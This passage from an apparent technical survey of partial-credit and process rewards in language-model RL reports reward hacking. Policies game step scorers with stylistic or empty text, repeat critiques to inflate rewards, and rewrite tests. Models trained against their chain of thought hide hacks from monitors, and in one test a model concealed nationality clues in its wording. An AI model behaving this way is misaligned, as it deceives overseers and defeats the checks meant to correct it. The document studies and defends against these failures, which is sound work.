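The gate removes the incentive to polish wrong answers, but it also removes the rubric's benefit, because eight wrong answers all score zero again. The blend keeps that benefit. When a group has no correct answer, the blend multiplies every score by the same factor. GRPO's normalization cancels that factor, so the advantages are the same as with the plain sum.

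Under the blend, a model that gives up on correctness can still earn some reward. A model that always writes polished wrong answers averages 0.25, the same as one that gives a bare correct answer a third of the time and otherwise scores zero. Under the plain sum, the first model averages 0.5, the same as one that always gives a bare correct answer.

Rubrics can also include vetoes. In Tian and colleagues' scheme, an answer that commits a pitfall, such as a typical hallucination about the image, loses both its answer credit and its rubric credit. Yu and colleagues give zero to answers that get stuck repeating themselves or mix languages.

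Yu and colleagues' judge marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 instead of yes or no. An answer that only partly meets two essential criteria scores zero, just as if it had failed one. Half marks help GRPO distinguish between answers, because the physics rubric has 21 possible scores with them and 11 with yes-or-no verdicts. Yu and colleagues also stretch the scores on each criterion within a group, so the best of several near misses can reach half marks and pass the gate. This makes their gate less harsh than the one in the table.

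Using several criteria can also reduce the judge's noise. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors on separate criteria partly cancel in the sum, but errors shared by all the verdicts do not. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. With four criteria weighted 5, 2, 2 and 1, errors cancel only about as well as with three equally weighted criteria.

### How rubric rewards developed

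Gunjal and colleagues worked on medical and scientific questions that a simple checker could not grade. For each of about 40,000 questions, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using groups of 16 sampled answers per question, and a small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

They compared the weighted sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. The single rating worked better overall, and they found fixed weights brittle. They applied the single rating to HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, training on 3,500 of the conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

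| Training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the gain therefore came from giving the judge better information rather than from splitting the grade into criteria. The importance labels added nothing in another test, where the full rubric scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them.

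None of these baselines uses a right-or-wrong reward. GPT-4o-mini also graded the paper's main HealthBench results, so the policy may have learned that judge's preferences. The rubric-trained models also did better on GPQA, where the judge's preferences matter little because the questions are multiple-choice. The relative gain there was up to 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

Since then, rubrics have spread to tasks that do have checkable answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics as a complement to right-or-wrong rewards. It cites a study in which combining right-or-wrong rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. It also cites work in mathematics that penalizes spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

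Judging each criterion separately is now common, but it multiplies the number of judge calls. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, has the judge assess one criterion at a time. With groups of 16 answers and 7.5 criteria per question, as in Gunjal and colleagues' data, this would take 120 verdicts per question in each update.

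### Grading proofs

Rubrics suit proofs because a proof can be partly right. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to prove that n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is never divisible by 2024. The expression equals n(n+1)(n+2) + 1. The product of three consecutive whole numbers is even, so the expression is odd and can't be divisible by 2024, which is even. One attempt had the right idea but did not prove that the product is always even. Another fabricated a derivation and guessed 337. A judge giving a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, while grading with a rubric gave them 0.77 and 0.23.

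GRPO normalizes scores within each group, so the wider gap would matter little if the judge were perfectly consistent. The wider gap helps because it makes noise in the judge's scores less likely to reverse the order. But this is one example that the researchers chose to illustrate their method.

The wording of a rubric can change a grade substantially. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), a student's solution to a problem about a series received 3 out of 3 points under a flexible rubric that accepted more than one method, but 2 under a fixed list of points. The human teaching assistant had also given it 3.

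A rubric that marks every answer down by the same amount would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged, but a rubric that suits one valid method more than another would steer the model toward the method it suits. These examples don't show whether training on such grades makes a model better at proofs.

### Partial credit against right or wrong on the same tasks

Few experiments train a model on the same tasks with and without partial credit. Tian and colleagues ran one of the cleaner ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting checkpoint on 50,248 questions about charts, diagrams, documents and other images. One run rewarded only the final answer. Another combined that reward with a rubric score based on about seven criteria per question. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the criteria, and a large Qwen model scored the responses against them.

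In a further run, the judge quoted the sentence that supported its verdict on each criterion, and the software gave credit for that criterion only to tokens up to the end of that sentence. Mistakes after that point therefore received no credit for the criterion, though earlier mistakes still did.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, also on questions about images, with three sets of training data. For each set, they compared a right-or-wrong reward with a gated rubric and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The table also includes Pu and colleagues' AppWorld run, in which the reward depended on the share of tests the agent passed.

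| Tasks | Right or wrong | Partial credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, share of tests passed | 79.5 | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Tian: general and academic questions, rubric | 66.25 | 67.74 | +1.49 |
| Tian: the same, with located credit | 66.25 | 68.04 | +1.79 |
| Tian: visual mathematics, charts and logic, with located credit | 61.94 | 62.45 | +0.51 |
| Yu: ViRL training data | 76.4 | 77.7 | +1.3 |
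| Yu: OpenMMR training data | 76.4 | 78.1 | +1.7 |
| Yu: DeepVision training data | 77.4 | 78.2 | +0.8 |

Rubrics helped in every comparison on image questions, by 0.5 to 1.8 points. These gains are modest, but on Tian and colleagues' general and academic questions, reinforcement learning with the right-or-wrong reward had added only 1.32 points, so the rubric more than doubled the gain.

Five sixths of the gain on those questions came from grading the whole answer more finely. Assigning credit to specific parts of the answer added only 0.30 points, and even that may have another cause, because the same run also normalized each criterion separately. Similarly, most of PRPO's gain on MATH-500 with its smaller model came from giving the whole answer a single average step score.

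Both papers' figures need some caution. Tian and colleagues' runs used different batch sizes, and the rubric lowered some scores, including a drop from 52.16 to 49.37 on MathVerse, a set of geometry and other visual problems. Yu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. This inflates both methods' scores and favours the method whose scores fluctuate more. Comparing only the best checkpoints also leaves out their finding that the right-or-wrong runs tended to stall or decline later in training while the rubric runs held up.

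In code, partial credit usually means rewarding the model for the share of tests it passes, which needs no judge. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared this with rewarding only a full pass, using a 4-billion-parameter model that could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. Cheating started slightly later with partial credit, but the difference was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the model cheated almost the same amount under both rewards, and its honest performance was only slightly better with partial credit.

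The delay occurs because partial credit reduces the advantage a cheat receives. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 cheats and gets full marks. If the other 15 all score zero, the cheat's normalized advantage is +3.87. If five of them pass no tests, five pass 30% and five pass 60%, its advantage is +2.25. Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 cheats received a lower average advantage under partial credit. Partial credit also weakens the signal from a rare honest solution in the same way.

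The medical studies don't compare rubrics with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with other scores from a judge. The MetaRubric study, described next, compares several rubric-trained models on PubMedQA, where every question has a known answer of yes, no or maybe, but it has no run trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

### Credit for things the answer leaves out

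A rubric is useful only if the judge applies its criteria accurately. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit", meaning credit for information or an action that the answer does not contain.

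One experiment tested whether judges give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. It used 1,000 answers that a judge had credited during training. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, deleted whatever each answer needed to meet one criterion and left the general remarks in place. The training judge then scored the edited answers. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0% of the criteria, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only general remarks, the judges gave credit for 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting general remarks did.

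Errors of this size can change what the model learns. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, an answer that met only the method criterion had an advantage of zero. If the judge also credits that answer with a check it doesn't contain, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and its advantage to +0.91. When Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with either judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

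Their main fix gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest:

$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{satisfied}},\; u_k^{\text{covered}},\; u_k^{\text{supported}})$$

The scores measure whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it includes the required information or action at all, and whether the evidence supports it. For example, an answer that gives the wrong sample size for a study addresses the requirement but does not meet it. An extra reward comes from a multiple-choice quiz instead of the judge. A small model reads only the policy's answer and then takes the quiz on the facts that answer should contain. Fan and Yoon kept only questions that the small model could not answer without the policy's response.

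MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and adjusts their weights between stages of training. It keeps a new wording only if grades based on it agree better with those of a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and if a separate review confirms that the wording preserves the original requirement.

| PubMedQA accuracy (%) | GRPO | Best other method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
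| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

The paper's headline gains of 6 to 20 points are over plain GRPO. The method's lead over the best of three improved versions of GRPO is only 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one training run per setting. Training the 4-billion-parameter model without the evidence checks lowered its score on the hard part of HealthBench by 1.2 points, about half of its lead over GRPO there.

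A model retrained from the start with the finished, rewritten rubric scored 9.0% on the same benchmark, below the 10.6% from GRPO with the original rubric and barely above the untrained model's 8.8%. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of updates matters, because the rubric follows the policy's current mistakes. The result also suggests that a developer could not just reuse the finished rubric.

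### Letting a program check what it can

Yu and colleagues try to leave fewer decisions to the judge. When a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, a number or a position in the image, a language model only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The extractor is not given the target, so it cannot copy it. A judge grades the criteria that depend on meaning. It is not shown the image, because it might then work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

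About 61% of the criteria in the grading model's training data were checkable. Training raised the model's accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%, but it still made at least one mistake on about one answer in eight, because each answer has several criteria.

They then tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers of four kinds. The table gives the share of criteria that the grader wrongly credited, for the two kinds where that share was highest. In the last three rows, the researchers changed one safeguard at a time.

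| Set-up | No final answer | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Grader sees the target values | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program, judge only | 15.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was between 94.6% and 95.3% in every row, so testing only on ordinary answers would not have shown a need for the safeguards. The safeguards helped, but the grader still wrongly credited 18% of criteria on answers written to mislead it. On those answers, this error was more common on criteria checked by a program (21.4%) than on those decided by a judge (13.7%). The program compares values exactly, but a misleading answer can still cause the language model to extract a value that the answer never gave.

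### Weighting criteria by how well they separate answers

Rubric weights usually reflect how much each criterion matters to whoever wrote the rubric, not how much it helps to rank the current answers. A criterion that all eight answers meet, or all eight fail, adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't affect the ranking. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that between 52% and 81% of criteria were unanimous in this way, depending on the model and the data.

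Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams. It treats an answer like a student with an unknown ability z, and each criterion like an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The probability that an answer meets criterion j is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average. Two answers with the same point total can therefore get different rewards.

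The method ignores the rubric's own weights, which could be a problem if one criterion matters much more than the rest. In the physics example, suppose all four criteria discriminate equally well (a = 1), correctness is hard (b = 1), the other three are easy (b = −0.5), and quality varies across answers with a standard deviation of 1. The polished wrong answer then gets a reward of about +0.45 and the bare correct answer about −0.5, because three easy failures count as strong evidence of a weak answer. A plain sum would have scored them equally. Yazdani and colleagues state that their model is for rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared quality, which excludes a rubric that trades correctness against presentation.

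The experiments compared the method with GRPO, which used a plain weighted sum of the criteria as its reward, on four sets of medical, scientific and general questions. The score is the share of criteria that the trained model's answers met, averaged over the four sets. With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the score from 71.0% to 73.4%, and the new method raised it to 75.1%. With two other models, the new method scored 0.2 points lower and 0.1 points higher than GRPO, respectively. The benefit may therefore be specific to the first model, or partly due to chance, since each condition had only one training run.

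The reduction in judge calls may be more useful. The same estimates show which criteria would reveal most about these answers, so the judge can start with those and skip the rest. With the judge checking only half the criteria, the 4-billion-parameter model still scored within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging. Judging was the slowest stage of training, and halving it cut the time for each update by 24% to 29%. Choosing half the criteria at random and using the plain weighted sum lowered the score by 2.3 points.

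Repeated judging may not reveal the errors that Fan and Yoon describe. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same criteria three separate times, and on average only 1.3% of verdicts differed from the majority. The judge was consistent, but a judge that credited missing content every time would be just as consistent. Deleting the required content and judging the answer again tests for that error directly.

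## Checking whether the denser signal is being gamed

Fan and Yoon's deletion test reveals one mistake a judge can make. Any such mistake compounds in training, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common whether or not the scores are correct. The table lists the denser signals roughly in order of how much a model can gain from such mistakes, from least to most.

| Signal | What the model could raise without doing the task better |
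|---|---|
| Prefix baseline, including a value model at λ = 1 | Nothing beyond the flaws of the final checker |
| Value model with λ below 1 | The predicted score in the middle of an answer, until the value model learns better |
| Rubric | Easy criteria, and criteria the judge credits by mistake |
| Judge's score for each turn | The number of turns that look useful |
| Fixed step scorer | The number of steps, their style, or how little they assert |

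Baselines and value models leave a rollout's total reward unchanged, while rubrics, judges and step scorers change it. The order of those last three, from least to most open to gaming, is a judgement. A rubric gives reward once, for the finished answer, so extra turns earn nothing. A judge that rates turns gives reward at every turn, and in the video-editing study the agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns. A fixed step scorer comes last because it is usually a small model, and three teams that trained on learned scores alone saw their policies collapse.

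None of these signals fixes a flawed final checker. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by their target: surface features such as length, the reasoning, the evaluator, or the environment, as when an agent rewrites the tests that grade it. An agent can rewrite tests even when the reward is only right or wrong. Better credit assignment would then teach the exploit faster, because it would credit the turn that changed the tests.

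### Whether value models are immune

A value model is immune to gaming only at λ = 1. In the earlier example, writing "let me double-check this" raises the prediction by 0.1 without changing the true success rate. If the prediction stays at that level until the end, the phrase's average credit is

$$0.1 \times (1 - \lambda^{d})$$

where d is the number of tokens between the phrase and the end. For a phrase halfway through a 10,000-token answer, the recipes described earlier give:

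| Setting | Weight of the final score | Unearned credit |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 (VAPO) | under 0.0001 | +0.10 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.29 | +0.07 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.72 | +0.03 |
| λ = 1 | 1 | 0 |

Recipes with a large α are therefore much less exposed than VAPO.

The protection against gaming comes from how training uses the prediction, and a model that predicts success is no harder to game than other scorers. One of the step scorers in the next test, from the company Skywork, estimates the chance that a partial answer will succeed, as a value model does. When researchers froze this scorer and used its estimate as the reward, the policy learned to raise the estimate without solving more problems.

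Retraining the scorer only partly solves the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots. The risk is smaller for a value model, which is trained on real outcomes, than for a scorer trained on another model's judgments.

### Stress tests of step scorers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three open step scorers for mathematics under increasing pressure, two from Skywork with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and one from Qwen with 7 billion. For the Skywork scorers, an answer's score was the estimate after its last step. For Qwen's scorer, which looks for the first error, it was the lowest step score.

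Tiwari and colleagues began by editing existing solutions and comparing the scores before and after. Rewording a solution should not change its score, and it lowered the average by at most 0.04. Edits that broke the logic or separated a solution from its question should have lowered the score sharply. The average drop from these edits ranged from 0.07 to 0.85 for Qwen's scorer and from 0.15 to 0.45 for Skywork's larger one, depending on the edit. They describe Skywork's scorer as better at detecting a solution paired with the wrong question, but the average drop they report is larger for Qwen's (0.32 against 0.20).

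They then attacked the scorers, using full access to the scorers' internals to find short additions that raised the scores of wrong answers. They developed each attack on eight AIME 2024 answers and tested it on eight from AIME 2025. Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 with ordinary GRPO, using only the step scorer's reward and making no attempt to mislead the scorer.

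| Scorer | Wrong answers before the attack | After the attack | Reward in ordinary training | Accuracy in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 | above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.32 | 0.38 | not run | not run |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0% |

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, attacked the same Qwen scorer by searching automatically for edits to correct solutions that made the final answer wrong but raised the score. The search sorted the edits into 25 categories and kept the strongest in each, to show how many kinds of weakness the scorer had.

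Using the lowest step score instead of the average made exploits fewer and much weaker but did not eliminate them. On GSM8K's school-level problems, the search found 44 exploits with averaging and one with the lowest score. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it found 41 and 19 respectively, and the largest gain was 0.232 with averaging and 0.020 with the lowest score.

The 44 exploits came from 18 of 107 problems, and the score rose by more than 0.1 on only four problems. Another scorer, from the RLHFlow project, had hundreds of exploits, but none raised its score by more than 0.005.

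### Repairing a scorer and certifying the repair

Shihab and Afrin also fine-tuned Qwen's scorer on exploits from one set of problems and attacked it again on 54 others. The number of exploitable problems fell from eight to between two and four, and the largest score gain from an attack fell from 0.333 to about 0.2. The repaired scorer was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its scores became somewhat less accurate as probabilities. Exploits found by random search repaired it just as well as those from the more elaborate search.

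Shihab and Afrin prove that a scorer's safety cannot be inferred from the share of its known weaknesses repaired, because the one category left out may be the worst. In a simulation with 576 categories of known severity, repairing 96% of them left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst, and repairing 99.8% left one 15% as severe.

A real worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between attacks:

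$$\text{worst remaining gain} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

Here ε is the largest gain left among the attacks the tester has checked, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one, and L is the maximum rate at which the gain can change with distance. Nobody knows r for ordinary language. When Shihab and Afrin put in rough values from their search, the limit stayed at 0.48 until they had covered all 25 categories. That is higher than the largest gain they had found on GSM8K.

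### Ordinary training and deliberate attack

Ordinary training doesn't reliably expose the same weaknesses as a deliberate attack. Skywork's small scorer failed under both. Qwen's held up against the attack, which lowered its scores, but in ordinary training the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 steps. It did this by writing a single opening sentence that announced it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no mistakes because it contained no mathematics.

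The difference probably comes from what each could change. Tiwari and colleagues' attack added text to an existing answer, while a policy can also leave things out. Shihab and Afrin's search started from complete solutions, and they trained no policy. The policy that collapsed was trained on the lowest step score, even though their result for that kind of score would have suggested that Qwen's scorer was nearly safe on easy problems. PURE, which also uses the minimum, collapsed too when it had no outcome reward.

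When trained with Skywork's scorer, the policy learned to write elaborate, flawed solutions. To see what the scorer rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rewording, so 43% of the gain depended on style. The rest of the gain didn't reflect more solved problems either, since accuracy hardly rose.

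The same comparison shows the limits of testing on ordinary text. Rewording lowered the larger Skywork scorer's average by only 0.02 on existing solutions, but it lowered the smaller scorer's average by 0.17 on solutions from a policy trained against that scorer. A short training run against the scorer is therefore also a useful test.

These runs are close to a worst case. The policy could initially solve almost no AIME problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward through better solutions, and no outcome reward discouraged gaming. The runs show that the scorers can fail badly as the only reward, but they don't measure how often a mixed reward fails.

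### Repeated critiques

A mixed reward can also fail, as it did when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their judge reads two answers, writes a critique and says which is better. An outcome reward is weak here because a blind guess is right half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and one 7-billion-parameter judge did so with 44%.

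The researchers therefore added a process reward for critiques that matched what a human reviewer had written. They first based this reward on recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique covered. The model learned to write as many criticisms as possible, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They then switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant points.

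Late in longer runs, the model also learned to raise the process reward by repeating the same critique. Its responses became extremely long, and the outcome reward fell. The researchers changed the instructions for the model that compares the critiques so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

Their reward also has a general safeguard, which is to pay the process reward only when the verdict is right:

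$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the process reward. The rule ensures that no wrong verdict outscores a right one, but the model can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy to earn the process reward more often. If λ is 1, a judge that is right 70% of the time and earns the process reward in half of those cases averages 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. A judge that is right 60% of the time and earns it in 90% of those cases averages 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14.

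In the ablation, judges trained without any process reward averaged 61.6% over seven benchmarks, and those trained without the safeguard averaged 62.8%. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Using the listed scores, the safeguard added about 0.6 points. Without it, the process reward also stagnated or declined late in training.

### The cost of rewarding written reasoning

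Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor reading this reasoning caught reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved, but the researchers report this benefit only under light optimization.

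Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when the training signal acts on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures, which come from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
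- Signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, hacks not mentioned in the reasoning became about four times as common, while those mentioned fell by only a tenth. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent decline in hacking. In a comparable run where the training signal was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning is probably why more hacks went unmentioned.

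Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that training against a model's reasoning, even by accident, can lead the model to hide bad behaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. If developers use that model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor may partly inherit the habit.

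A denser signal puts pressure on the model to hide problems in its reasoning whenever the scorer reads that reasoning. For example, a judge that marks down a turn for "I'll just guess here" teaches the model to guess without admitting it. Zhao and colleagues' video-editing judge avoided this because it did not see the agent's separate reasoning text. Baselines and value models do not score the wording of the reasoning.

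A training setting that looks harmless can also put pressure on a model's reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that a KL penalty led open models to cheat while their reasoning described solving the task honestly. This is probably because the penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, even as the behaviour changes. CANOPY and other recipes use the same penalty to keep training stable, so developers who add it should check whether the reasoning still matches the actions.

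### Step supervision as a safety measure

Despite these problems, some safety researchers favour supervising steps instead of results. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn a long chain of actions that is rewarded only at the end, even if nobody understands the plan or would approve of it. If each step's reward depends only on an overseer's opinion of that step, the model gets no extra reward for the chain's final result.

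Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones. The method thus gives up the very information that credit assignment tries to recover.

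They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that must pass them | Wrote correct but trivial tests, and the code did badly on better held-out tests | Earned less training reward but did better on the held-out tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hid clues to nationality in the wording and used them | Reached about the best score possible without nationality |
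| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera, in a small grid world | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one block, as intended |

The first two tasks used a Gemini 1.5 Flash model and had only two steps. In the loan task, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality but almost never found one. The penalty did not cause the model to hide nationality, since the model still hid it in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of it.

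In these tests, models given ordinary training hacked the reward even though they also received step-level scores, so MONA's protection came from keeping later rewards from reaching earlier steps. Most of the step-reward methods described earlier add their scores to an outcome reward that reaches every turn, so they make the signal denser without gaining this protection.

The source of the approval also matters. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The agent again conveyed the applicant's nationality, but through the tone of its summary. This approval is the kind of success estimate that VinePPO uses, but used as a reward. Even an accurate estimate of a flawed outcome score has the same flaw. A value model at λ = 0 has a similar weakness, because each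 token's credit depends only on the next change in a prediction that was itself learned from outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward almost by definition, since the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. In the grid world, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well when approval was noisier, though some settings still gave good performance without hacking. The experiments do not measure how much reward MONA loses on long, realistic agent tasks.

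MONA also does not stop hacks that take a single step, such as code that returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people can no longer judge.

### What to track during a run

Before the main run, train a small policy against the new signal alone for a few hundred steps and read its answers. This test caught the weakness in Qwen's scorer that a deliberate attack had missed. During the main run, track the following:

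| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out outcome | Tasks outside the training set, graded by a checker that plays no part in training | Flat or falling while process reward rises |
| Process reward | Average per rollout and per step | Close to its maximum while many tasks still fail |
| Length | Tokens and turns per rollout, including the extremes | Steady growth without better results, or a sudden collapse |
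| Repetition | Share of sentences or tool calls that repeat earlier ones in the rollout | Any sustained rise |
| Completion rate | Share of rollouts that submit a real answer before a limit cuts them off | A fall |
| Sensitivity to style | Drop in process reward when another model rewords a sample of answers | A larger drop than at the start of training |
| Unmentioned shortcuts | A sample of solutions, checked for shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out | A rising share |

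The result of the last check must stay out of the reward, or it will create the pressure it is meant to detect.

It is reasonable to stop the run if process reward rises while the held-out outcome falls over two evaluations in a row. A single fall may be chance, because with 200 tasks and a 50% success rate, the difference between two independent evaluations has a standard error of 5 points. One fall is enough if length, repetition or completion rate changes sharply at the same time, as happened in the critique and video-editing runs. These thresholds are rules of thumb, and a team with more held-out tasks can act on smaller changes.

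The next step after stopping is to go back to the last checkpoint before the two curves separated and read rollouts from both sides of that point to find what the model was exploiting. You can then fix the scorer, or lower its weight so that the outcome reward dominates. If the held-out outcome is flat rather than falling, lowering the weight without stopping is enough at first.

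## Measuring the gain per rollout and its cost

If the held-out score keeps rising, the model is probably not gaming the denser signal, but extra rollouts might have produced the same rise for less money. A team can find out by plotting held-out score from the same runs against rollouts, total compute and wall-clock time. The first curve shows how much the model improves for a given number of rollouts, and the other two show how much compute and time the improvement took.

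*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), on how to divide a fixed sampling budget, gives the number of rollouts in a run as

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

where B_p is the number of prompts per batch, n the rollouts per prompt and M the number of update steps. The steps have to run one after another, but the rollouts within a step can run side by side. A run with 8,192 rollouts in each of 100 steps uses as many rollouts as one with 1,024 in each of 800 steps. With enough machines, it could finish in about an eighth of the time.

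### What to hold equal

Both methods should start from the same model and use the same tasks and checker. They also need equal tuning, which can matter more than the credit method. *DAPO* (2025) reports that plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME 2024 with a 32-billion-parameter model. Five changes to truncation, clipping, length penalties, loss averaging and sampling raised the score to 50%, though none of them assigns different advantages to tokens within the same answer. If a new credit method had included these changes and its baseline had not, the comparison would have shown a 20-point gain unrelated to credit assignment.

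Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026), in *Let Credit Follow Computation*, tuned their method, CompPO, and GRPO equally. CompPO trains a small value model on the policy's internal activations and lets the factor by which GAE shrinks later credit vary from token to token, depending on how concentrated the policy's attention was. The researchers tried the same nine combinations of learning rate and KL penalty for both methods, then ran each method's best setting with five seeds. Every run trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 200 steps with 16 rollouts per step.

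| Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, 4× rollouts (1 run) | CompPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems, best checkpoint | – | 56.2 | 58.0 | 61.7 |
| Held-out problems, last checkpoint | 42.4 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 61.4 |
| Seven other benchmarks, last checkpoint | 58.2 | 57.5 | 60.2 | 61.7 |

CompPO leads GRPO by 7.6 points at the last checkpoint but by 5.5 at the best one, so a team should decide before training how it will choose a checkpoint. On the other benchmarks, GRPO left the model slightly worse than it was before training. Giving GRPO four times as many rollouts reduced CompPO's lead on those benchmarks from about four points to 1.5. Shi and colleagues did not record running time or memory, so the comparison covers only the first of the three curves.

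The formulas also make it hard to attribute the gain to better credit assignment. CompPO's factor cannot exceed about 0.8, and it multiplies both the policy's credit and the value model's targets at every token. Fifty tokens before the end, the final score should have at most 0.002% of its full weight. Answers could run to 16,000 tokens, so nearly all the reasoning should get almost no signal from the outcome, unless errors in the value model carry the signal further back.

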